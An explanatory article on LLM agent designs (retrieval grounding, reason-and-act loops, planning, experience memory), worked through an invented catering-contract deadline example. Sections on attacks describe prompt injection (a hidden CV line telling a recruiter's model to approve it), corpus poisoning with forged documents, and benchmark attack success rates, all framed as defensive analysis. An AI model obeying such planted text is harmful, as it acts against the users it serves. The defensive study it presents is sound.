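# Design paradigms for LLM agents: retrieval grounding, reason-and-act loops, planning and learning from experience

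## What an LLM agent is and how the designs differ

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which software tools to call, reads what they return, and repeats this until it stops or is stopped. Some tools only look things up, like a search engine or a calendar. Others send an email, edit a file or pay a bill. These agents now write and repair software, answer customers and work through large collections of documents. After collecting 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a plain one, that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

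That definition doesn't specify what decides the next step in the loop. Agent designs differ mostly on this point, and the choice affects both how an agent handles unexpected events and what untrusted text can make it do.

### From writing text to taking action

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. It can take into account only the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the tool descriptions and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens on current Claude models. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, so forty irrelevant search results may leave an agent worse off than four good ones, even when all forty fit.

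By itself, the model can only produce text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model calls a tool by writing a structured request in that format, such as the email tool's name with a recipient and a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that ordinary software then reads the request, performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same cycle for its own models.

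An observation is the text that a tool call returns to the model. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the reasoning, calls and observations in order. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the harness, and defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Because every call passes through the harness, it can refuse a call, hold it until a person approves, or end the run after a set number of rounds. These limits apply whatever the model writes, whereas the model may not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions.

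### A constructed example

One invented example illustrates all the designs. On 20 November a manager asks an office assistant to check whether the notice deadline in the company's catering contract has passed and, if not, to email the caterer a cancellation. The contract renews on 31 January and requires 60 days' notice, so the deadline is 2 December. The company's files also contain a superseded version of the contract that requires 90 days, which would put the deadline at 2 November. The assistant has tools for searching documents, reading files, checking the current date, and sending email.

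The assistant should answer "no, twelve days remain" and send one email to the caterer. If it finds only the old version of the contract, it will report that the deadline passed eighteen days ago and send nothing, and the contract will renew. No step in that trajectory looks wrong, because the search returned a contract, the arithmetic was correct, and the assistant appears cautious.

### The agent as a rule from history to next call

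There is a more exact definition than Willison's, and it makes the designs easier to compare. An agent is a rule that maps the history of calls and observations to the next call. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write the history after $t$ calls as

$$h_t = \langle o_0, x_1, o_1, \ldots, x_t, o_t \rangle,$$

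where $o_0$ is the user's instruction, each $x_i$ is a call and each $o_i$ is the observation that came back. The agent takes $h_t$ and gives $x_{t+1}$. Ending the run counts as a call. The rule may involve chance, so the same history can lead to different calls on different runs, and one good run is weak evidence about the next.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) fills in how a language model implements such a rule. Software first turns the history into a text, $\phi(h_t)$. The model then produces a continuation $y$, drawn from its distribution $q$ over possible continuations. Finally a parser, $\psi$, extracts a call from $y$. The probability that the agent makes call $a$ is the probability that the model writes something the parser reads as $a$:

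$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \mathbb{P}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid \phi(h_t))}\,[\psi(y) = a].$$

If the model writes something malformed, the parser extracts no call, and the harness typically retries or falls back on a default.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that sense or change something outside themselves. In their definition, only calls to the environment lengthen the history $h_t$, not reasoning inside the model. A system that deliberates for ten minutes and then answers has gained no new information about the world, so it doesn't count as an agent. The definition also helps explain a security risk, because observations are part of $h_t$ and whoever wrote the text in an observation therefore has some influence over the next call.

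An agent's rule for choosing actions depends on both the model and its harness, which is the prompting, tool routing, memory management and orchestration around the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) separates the model's own choices from the harness's contribution. A success rate measured with one harness may not hold when a buyer uses the same model with another.

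### Calls that inspect and calls that change

An agent can search the files, open a contract and ask for the date without changing anything, but sending the cancellation has an effect. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call these two kinds of call epistemic and ontic, but the plainer terms "inspecting" and "state-changing" are enough here. An agent can usually repeat an inspecting call with little downside, but it cannot undo a state-changing call such as sending an email.

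Their experiment suggests that agents inspect their environment too little. They gave agents planning tasks in a simulated environment where any action that was impossible in the current state ended the run. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. No configuration solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and now old, so the 40% should not be taken as an estimate for current systems. It is still worth testing whether an agent acts without inspecting first if it can send messages, make payments or delete data.

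Tools can carry labels that mark the difference. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has four labels, which state whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. Under the standard, software should assume that an unlabelled tool is risky on all four counts. The labels are only hints, and a dishonest supplier can mark a tool read-only even though it deletes files. For a guarantee, the protocol's maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing (running the tool in an isolated environment).

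Read-only actions can also be unsafe. Opening the caterer's latest PDF changes nothing in the company's files, but it puts the caterer's words into the context window of a system that can send email, and those words could influence what it sends.

### What decides the next step

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A slightly finer division by control flow, meaning the order of steps in a run and whatever decides it, gives four designs.

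In a fixed retrieval pipeline, the developer's code sets the steps, and they are the same for every question. The code runs a search on the user's question and places the returned passages in the context window, and the model writes an answer from them. If the search returns only a superseded contract, the pipeline does not search again. This is the basic form of retrieval grounding, which most of the literature calls retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a pipeline is not an agent by the definition above, because the model does not choose which calls to make. It is included in the comparison because it is enough for many tasks and because the other designs often contain one as a tool.

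In a reason-and-act loop, whose original form is ReAct, the model decides what to do one step at a time: it reasons, makes a call, reads the observation and reasons again. The catering assistant can notice that its search returned two contracts, open both and work out which is in force, even though nobody told it to expect two. Builders commonly set a maximum number of steps because they can't know in advance how many the model will take. A misleading observation immediately affects the model's next decision.

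In a plan-first design, a list or program of steps exists before execution begins and determines what the agent does. For the catering task, the plan might be to find the contract, extract the notice period, get the date, and email the caterer if the deadline lies ahead. The manager can inspect the plan before anything happens. The agent reads the contract only after the plan is written, so text in the contract can't influence how it was written, and some defences against hostile text rely on this by holding the plan fixed. The plan is also based on the assumption that there is one contract to find. If that is wrong, whether the agent recovers depends on how freely it may revise the plan.

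The fourth design adds experience memory to any of these, so that the agent can use lessons from earlier runs when it chooses an action. The agent stores notes, procedures or code outside the model and reads them back later, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. In Reflexion, an early example, the agent writes itself a comment on a failed attempt before trying again. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) gives the general form, in which the agent at step $t$ retrieves the part of its store $\mathcal{M}$ relevant to the current observation, $m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$, and chooses its action based on the instructions, the observation and $m_t$. In the catering task, an October note that contracts often exist in several versions would let the agent succeed, but a note that catering contracts require 90 days' notice would make it fail, and the manager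 reading November's trajectory might not know where the 90-day figure came from.

Working systems mix these designs, so it makes more sense to ask what decides each step than which design the whole product has. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report a shift in practice towards systems where developers specify the stages, the permitted transitions and the points for human approval, while the model makes the decisions within each stage. The catering assistant could reasonably use a fixed pipeline for its first search, a loop for comparing the two contracts, and a rule in code requiring a person to confirm every outgoing email.

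### Attacks, and three questions about any design

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from text that contains both instructions and documents. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that attackers can inject prompts without access to the system, by planting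 text where an application is likely to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection.

Corpus poisoning means planting false or hostile documents in the collection a system retrieves from. These documents may contain an injection but don't have to. A forged amendment that changes 60 days to 90 contains no commands, so a filter that looks for commands will pass it, and the assistant will miss the deadline just as it would with the superseded contract. The two documents are much alike as inputs to the model.

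Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which an attack, or a harmful request, achieves its aim. It depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests with a fixed set of attacks often overstate how well defences work. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack let through 28% of attacks once the attacker could rewrite the text after each failure.

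Three questions bring these risks to bear on a particular design.

1. Who can write text that the model reads?
2. What can that text change: an answer, an argument of a call, the next action, or later runs?
3. How long does the effect last?

The people who can supply text to the catering assistant include the caterer, who wrote part of the contract file and wants to keep the customer. The harm that hostile text can do depends on the design. In a fixed pipeline with no other tools, it can corrupt only the answer. Under a fixed plan, it may also alter an argument, such as the address to which the cancellation is sent. In a loop, it can prompt an action that nobody requested, and with experience memory it can affect later runs. An email sent to the wrong address cannot be undone, whereas a wrong answer lasts until somebody checks it and a stored lesson lasts until somebody deletes it.

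David C describes a simple rule, which he credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Read strictly, the rule forbids the catering task, since the assistant has to read the caterer's document and then write to the caterer in the company's name. Much useful office work similarly involves reading an outsider's text and then acting for the company. The Model Context Protocol maintainers apply Willison's "lethal trifecta" to combinations of tools that together provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The catering assistant has all three with only four tools.

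### The recurring test suites

Five collections of test tasks come up again and again in the research on these designs.

- HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- ALFWorld sets household chores, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, in a simulated home that the agent perceives and controls through text.
- WebArena sets tasks on working replicas of websites, among them a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service.
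- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-checked software problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the agent has to produce a working fix.
- AgentDojo tests agents under prompt injection; Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built it with 97 user tasks in office, messaging, travel and banking settings, and 629 security cases that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal.

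Recent SWE-bench Verified scores should be interpreted cautiously. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concludes that the suite is increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material has entered models' training data, and recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

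AgentDojo has grown since its release, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of user task and attack. Ordinary code determines each result by checking what actually changed, such as whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. They report the attack success rate and the share of user tasks the agent completes. Both figures are needed because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero while completing no tasks.

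## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

The facts stored in a language model's weights are fixed when training ends, and they may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. Training on public text also can't teach a model private details, such as the notice period in one company's catering contract. Retrieval grounding supplies the missing text when a question arrives. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to give a model knowledge that its weights don't hold, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

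The company could instead train the model further on its own files. That requires access to the weights, which suppliers of closed models don't give, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. The company would also have to retrain the model whenever a contract changed. Replacing a document in a search index is far cheaper, and readers can look at the passage that supports an answer.

### Leading models still guess

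A model that lacks a fact can say so or make something up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures which of these happens with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the current version 3,000 open-answer questions. The test's "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

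$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is calculated only over the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and declined or only partly answered the rest, not that half of all its answers were false.

In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Newer models do not always do better, since Carbon came out after Argon and has a higher rate. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the test's accuracy score, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That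 score counts only right answers, so it does not show how often a model guesses.

A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5 per hundred questions overall. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 48 and gives wrong answers to 50% of the questions it doesn't get right, which works out to about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred. Opus is the better choice for a trivia quiz, but Carbon might be better for contract deadlines, where a wrong answer does more harm than "I don't know".

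These figures measure recall without documents, so they don't predict how often a grounded system will be wrong. But they suggest testing such a system by removing the document that holds the answer and checking whether the model reports that the answer is missing.

### Splitting the documents and building the index

Most of the work in a retrieval pipeline happens before anyone asks a question. Documents are usually too long to search or read whole, so software cuts them into passages, or chunks. The simplest method is to cut after a fixed number of tokens and let neighbouring chunks overlap a little. This is fast and predictable, but it will split clauses. Tang and colleagues describe more careful methods, such as asking a language model where the subject changes, or cutting where a model's uncertainty about the next words jumps. These usually require an extra pass over the whole collection.

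A chunk can be a complete sentence and still lack context. "Either party may terminate on 60 days' written notice" is complete, but the caterer's name and the contract's date are on page one, in another chunk. Late chunking partly solves this. The embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for searching, processes the whole document first, and the software then pools the results for each chunk, so that each chunk's numbers reflect the surrounding text. For contracts, a simpler remedy is to split the text at the numbered clauses and attach the title, date and status (in force or superseded) to every chunk.

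Builders can also add information to the stored documents at this stage. Doc2query, an early method, generates questions that a document might answer and stores them with it, because people search with questions while documents contain statements. Other systems arrange the chunks in a tree of summaries, or in a graph that links people, firms and events. Tang and colleagues argue that builders should have to justify such structures, which help only when they supply information that similarity of wording can't. A link from each contract to the one it replaced would meet that standard, but a general graph of every name in the company's files might not.

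The index can take two forms, and many systems keep both. A keyword index lists, for each word, the chunks that contain it. An embedding index holds one vector (a list of numbers) per chunk.

### Keyword search and embedding search

The standard keyword method is BM25, which scores a passage $d$ against a question $q$ by adding up a contribution from each word they share:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\overline{|d|}\right)}.$$

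Here $f(t,d)$ is how often word $t$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length and $\overline{|d|}$ is the average passage length. The factor $\mathrm{idf}(t)$ is larger for rare words, so "catering" counts for more than "the". The constant $k_1$ (commonly between 1.2 and 2) makes each further repetition of a word add less to the score, and $b$ (commonly 0.75) reduces the advantage of long passages.

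BM25 takes little compute and is hard to beat on exact strings such as invoice numbers, surnames and snippets of code. In one comparison that Tang and colleagues cite, an off-the-shelf version outperformed three popular embedding retrievers. But it handles paraphrase poorly, so a search for "cancel" won't match a clause that says "terminate".

Embedding search is better at matching different words that have the same meaning. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the score is their inner product, $q\cdot d$. Training pushes a question's vector towards passages that answer it and away from passages that don't, so "cancel" and "terminate" end up close together. The software computes all the passage vectors in advance, which makes the search fast. However, no model reads the question and the passage together, and this limits precision. ColBERT is a compromise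 that keeps a vector for every token and scores a passage by $\sum_i \max_j q_i\cdot d_j$, matching each question token with the nearest passage token. It is more precise but requires storing many more vectors.

### The limits of a single vector

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of any fixed length rule out some rankings. Take a table $A$ with a row for each question and a column for each passage, and put a 1 where the passage is relevant and a 0 where it isn't. Embedding search with vectors of length $d$ produces a table of scores whose rank is at most $d$, and it succeeds if the relevant passages outscore the others in every row. The smallest length that can succeed satisfies

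$$\mathrm{rank}_{\pm}(2A-\mathbf{1})-1\;\le\; d_{\min}\;\le\;\mathrm{rank}_{\pm}(2A-\mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a table of ones and $\mathrm{rank}_{\pm}$, the sign rank, is the lowest rank of any table with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. The lower bound takes one step to prove. Subtracting a suitable cut-off from each row of a successful score table makes the relevant entries positive and the rest negative, and this raises the rank by at most one. Tables of arbitrarily high sign rank exist, so no fixed length can handle every pattern of relevance.

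The LIMIT test contains 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions, such as "Who likes quokkas?", has exactly two matching profiles. Leading embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the right profiles among their top 100 results, while BM25 found more than 90%.

It is tempting to read the second result as a demonstration of the first, but the theorem doesn't explain what happened on LIMIT. If each question has $k$ relevant passages, vectors of length $2k$ are enough for a collection of any size. Assign each passage $j$ a different number $t_j$ and the vector $(t_j, t_j^2, \ldots, t_j^{2k})$. For a question whose relevant passages form the set $S$, the polynomial

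$$P(t)=-\prod_{s\in S}(t-t_s)^2$$

is zero at the relevant passages and negative at all the others. Its coefficients, without the constant term, serve as the question's vector. LIMIT has $k=2$, so four numbers per passage would do on paper, and the models that failed have hundreds or thousands.

This construction is unusable in practice because with a million passages it would have to detect a difference of 1 between sums whose terms are around $10^{24}$, and its vectors have nothing to do with meaning. But it shows that the length of the vectors can't be the only problem. Weller and colleagues themselves estimated, by adjusting vectors directly to fit such a test, that vectors of 512 numbers could handle about 500,000 passages, ten times as many as LIMIT contains. Unfamiliar material doesn't seem to be the only problem either, since training a model on similar questions barely helped. The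 rest of the problem seems to lie in how embedding models learn to represent lists of separate facts, but the cause is not settled.

A practical solution is to avoid relying on one vector alone. ColBERT-style models did much better on LIMIT than most single-vector models, and keyword search nearly solved it.

### Combining two rankings

Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. Tang and colleagues consider it a robust default, since the two methods fail on different questions. One way to merge is a weighted sum of the scores, but BM25 scores and inner products have different scales, so somebody has to tune the weights on sample questions. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher introduced in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

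$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)},$$

where the sum runs over the rankings and $k$ is usually 60.

Suppose the catering assistant searches for "notice period to cancel catering contract". The superseded contract uses nearly those words, but the current one says "terminate this Agreement", so keyword search ranks it last of four.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
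|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded contract, 90 days | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 |
| Current contract, 60 days | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.03202 |
| Email about catering prices | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200 |
| Staff handbook on notice periods | 3 | 4 | 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.03150 |

Fusion has narrowly moved the current contract out of last place, but the wrong contract still ranks first. The formula strongly favours passages that appear in both lists. A passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, less than the 2/121 for a passage ranked 61st in both.

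### Reranking and generation

The first search should miss as few relevant passages as possible, even if it also returns some irrelevant ones. A reranker then processes the question together with the candidates and reorders them by relevance. It is slower than the first search because its work can't start before the question arrives, but it has only a few dozen passages to process. Some rerankers score each candidate, others compare candidates in pairs or use a language model to sort the whole list, and newer ones also choose how many passages to keep. Further software may remove irrelevant sentences, since language models use long, noisy contexts poorly. A reranker would certainly move the email about prices down the list, but it has no basis for ranking 60 days above 90 unless the passages show which contract is in force.

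The model then writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, treated the choice of document as a matter of probability. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and retrieved documents $z$,

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a document, which grows with the inner product of the question and document vectors. The second is the probability that the model writes $y$ after reading that document. Because the whole expression is differentiable, the question's encoder and the generator can be trained together without anyone labeling which documents are relevant.

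The clearest evidence in "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" that the system uses its documents comes from swapping the index. The questions were about who held political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With an index of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system answered about 70% correctly. With the same model weights but the other year's index, it answered 12% or less correctly.

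One weakness of the formula is that it can't account for one contract replacing another, because the model reads each document separately. Suppose the retriever gives a weight of 0.6 to the old contract, which says "90 days", and 0.4 to the current one, which says "60 days". If the model repeats the figure in the document it is reading with probability 0.95 and gives the other figure with probability 0.02, the outdated answer "90 days" gets $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.02=0.578$, while "60 days" gets 0.392.

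Most current systems put all the passages in one prompt instead of summing over them. This works with any model, including closed ones, and lets the model compare the passages. But the model must also weigh the passages itself, and it may fail to use the right one or cite one that doesn't support its answer.

### Passing control to the model

An agent that searches only once can't correct a bad query. Some questions also need more than one search, because the second depends on what the first finds. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, the agent must first find out who directed it.

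IRCoT (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) alternates reasoning with retrieval. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, the software uses that sentence as the next query, and the model continues with the new passages in its context. With GPT-3, this raised recall, the share of needed passages found, by up to 21 percentage points and answer scores by up to 15. The alternation resembles ReAct's, but the code searches after every sentence, whether or not more information is needed. Tang and colleagues classify such loops by who makes the decisions, not by the number of rounds, so they don't count them as model-directed.

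Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide whether to search at all by writing special markers in its output. One marker calls for retrieval, and others indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is. Later systems such as Search-o1 went further, using prompting to let a reasoning model issue queries whenever it finds a gap in its knowledge.

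Search-R1, by Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), learns this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. In each attempt the model reasons, writes a query if it chooses to, reads the passages that come back, and repeats until it writes an answer. The training signal is very simple. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer $a^*$, apart from details such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise:

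$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x;\,R)}\big[\mathrm{EM}(a(y),a^*)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $R$ is the search engine, $y$ is the whole attempt and $a(y)$ is its final answer. The last term keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Training uses no examples of good searches, and the updates exclude the retrieved text because the model didn't write it.

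Jin and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries). The models searched the 2018 edition of Wikipedia and received three passages per search. Across seven tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact matches, against 30.4% for the same model with a single retrieval. The gain was about as large on Natural Questions as on HotpotQA, although one passage is usually enough to answer a Google query. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than extra searches, such as practice at giving short answers in the expected form.

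*Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effects by comparing several methods, run with Qwen2.5-7B, on four tests whose questions need more than one fact. The score is the share of responses that contain the reference answer.

| Method | What decides the searches | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | Code, once | 17.1% |
| IRCoT | Code, in a loop | 32.2% |
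| Search-o1 | The model, through prompting | 34.7% |
| Search-R1 | The model, after reinforcement learning | 46.3% |

Searching more than once in a fixed loop brings the largest gain, 15 points. Prompting the model to control the search itself adds only 2.5 more, and on HotpotQA the fixed loop beat Search-o1, 47.3% to 41.2%. Training then adds almost 12 points. So if a builder replaces a pipeline with a prompted search agent and results improve, most of the gain may come from the extra search rather than the model's freedom. But Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and today's leading models probably use that freedom better.

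### What has changed since Search-R1

A reward for the final answer says nothing about which searches helped. An attempt with five pointless queries and a lucky guess earns as much as one with two good queries. Several newer methods therefore reward searches one at a time, and Tang and colleagues count the price of a reliable signal among the field's open problems. HiPRAG has the model answer each step again, and asks a second model whether the search was necessary, which makes the label one more model's opinion. DeepRAG works out its labels in advance by trying both branches, searching and not searching, at each step. IGPO avoids a judge by measuring how much each turn raised the model's own probability of giving the right answer:

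$$r_t=p_\theta(a^*\mid h_t)-p_\theta(a^*\mid h_{t-1}),$$

with $h_t$ the history after turn $t$. A search that repeats an earlier one earns roughly nothing under this rule, while the search that turns up the current contract earns a lot.

The retriever can also learn from the agent's results. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic-R* that a passage may match a query well and still send the reasoning in the wrong direction. For each query in a trajectory, they take 20 candidate passages. A large model scores each passage's relevance from 0 to 100, and the agent continues from that passage to see whether it reaches the right answer. They rank the passages by correctness and use relevance only to break ties. The top passage becomes a positive training example if it led to a right answer and scored at least 60, and lower-ranked passages become negatives. The resulting retriever beat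 the standard ones on seven tests, and agents needed fewer searches with it.

This is close to the catering problem, where the superseded contract matches the query very well but leads to the wrong answer. The method would count the contract as a bad result because of that wrong answer, but it needs questions with known answers, and few companies have these for their own files. The experiments also used a single Wikipedia snapshot, so retrieval never involved choosing between old and new versions of the same page.

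Hao and colleagues tried to reduce wasted effort in training. They compared successful and failed attempts, wrote up the differences as advice, and gave the model that advice during training. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0%, compared with 53.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model.

None of this lets an agent find a document that isn't in the searchable collection. Tang and colleagues point out that in the systems they examined, the agent chooses what to search for but never changes the collection. If the company scanned the current contract as an image and nobody converted it to text, repeated searches will fail. They also warn that the usual tests overstate how well these systems perform. The evidence is typically a sentence or two from a public source older than the model, so a model can sometimes answer from memory and be scored as if it had found the answer by searching.

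### When one retrieval is enough

Extra searches take time, and on easy questions they can make answers worse. Adaptive-RAG uses a small trained classifier to sort questions by difficulty. Tang and colleagues quote its times as 0.35 seconds per question with no retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one retrieval and 27.18 seconds with several. On questions that needed only one retrieval, using several took nine times as long and lowered the score by 3.7 points. The classifier assigned 9% of questions to no retrieval, 53% to one and 38% to several. The average was therefore 12 seconds per question, less than half the time it would take to use several retrievals for every question. Current hardware is faster, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

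A classifier trained to decide which questions need a search fits one model and one collection, and gets worse when either changes. Asking the language model whether it needs to search requires an extra pass, which may take more computation than the keyword search it might save, and models are poor at predicting which questions they can answer correctly without searching. If nearly every question needs the company's files, it is simpler to search every time.

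One fixed retrieval is the better choice when a typical question has its answer in one place, the collection holds one valid version of each document, and the builder can write a query template that usually finds it. A help desk that answers from a current product manual is one example. The cost is predictable, and there is only one step to check when an answer is wrong. A small collection may not need retrieval, because it fits in the context window. Tang and colleagues report that, in studies comparing the two approaches, models that read everything scored 3.6% to 13.1% higher on average than models that retrieved, but cost much more to run.

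Model-directed retrieval is worth its overhead when nobody can specify the search in advance. This happens when the next query depends on an earlier finding, when documents contradict each other, or when users don't know which terms appear in their files.

### The catering contract, both ways

When a pipeline retrieves only once, its answer depends on how the builder set it up. The fused ranking above put the 90-day contract first, so a pipeline that passes on a single passage will report that the deadline has passed. Removing superseded contracts from the index is not enough to fix this. The email about prices would move up to first place on the keyword list and second on the embedding list, and its fused score of 0.03252 would beat the current contract's 0.03227. The pipeline would then find no notice period. It needs a reranker to put the clause above the email, or it needs to pass on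 several passages. If the old contract has to stay in the index, every passage should carry its date and status so that a model given both the 60-day and 90-day versions can tell which applies. A pipeline built this way finds the 60-day version in a single search.

With model-directed retrieval, the assistant can recover from the same poor ranking. It reads the 90-day clause, opens the file to check the dates, and sees that the contract has expired. It then searches for "catering agreement termination current term". This query is much closer to the current contract's wording, so this time keyword search finds it as well. The assistant reads the 60-day clause and correctly reports that twelve days remain.

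Nothing forces the assistant to make that second search. The 90-day clause answers the question completely, so an assistant that stops there has no gap to notice. Training on a single snapshot of Wikipedia gives it little practice at suspecting that a clear answer is out of date. Anyone testing such an assistant should therefore deliberately leave a superseded contract in the files and count how often the assistant also opens the contract that replaced it.

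## How retrieval grounding goes wrong

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because the search missed the right passage, the model misread it, or somebody forged the passage that was retrieved. A better search engine won't stop the model from misreading, and switching to a better model does little about forgery. The trajectory usually shows which of these happened, if the harness logs the retrieved passages as well as the answer.

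| What went wrong | What the trajectory shows | In the catering task |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the right text | The passage with the answer is not among the results | Only the superseded contract comes back |
| The text was insufficient, or the model ignored it | The passages don't settle the question, or they do and the answer differs | The assistant finds only page one of the contract and guesses the notice period |
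| The text was false | The answer matches a passage, and the passage is wrong | A forged amendment changes 60 days to 90 |
| The text carried instructions or private data | The answer contains something the user didn't ask for or shouldn't see | A hidden line in the caterer's PDF makes the assistant reveal a rival's prices |

### The search misses the right text

In the earlier example of the superseded contract, the model correctly reads the wrong version, and only someone who knows a newer contract exists can spot the mistake. Builders therefore need test questions with known source passages, and should check that the search finds those passages before they judge the answers.

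Retrieval often fails to find any relevant document, even in tidy collections. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top ten results included at least one relevant document. With BM25 keyword search, they did for 80.0% of queries on SciFact, a scientific collection, and 67.8% on NFCorpus, a medical one. Merging BM25 with an older semantic method, which scored only 45.3% on SciFact by itself, lowered the SciFact figure to 66.3%. Hybrid search is a sensible default only if both of its methods are reasonably good.

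### The text is insufficient, or the model ignores it

Retrieved passages can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a system can apply it during a run, when the correct answer is unknown.

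Page one of the current catering contract is insufficient because it has no notice clause. The current and superseded contracts together are also insufficient if neither has a date, because nothing shows which one applies. Adding their dates and status makes them sufficient. But the superseded contract alone is also sufficient, because it supports a definite answer. A sufficiency check can therefore catch missing text, but not text that is out of date or false.

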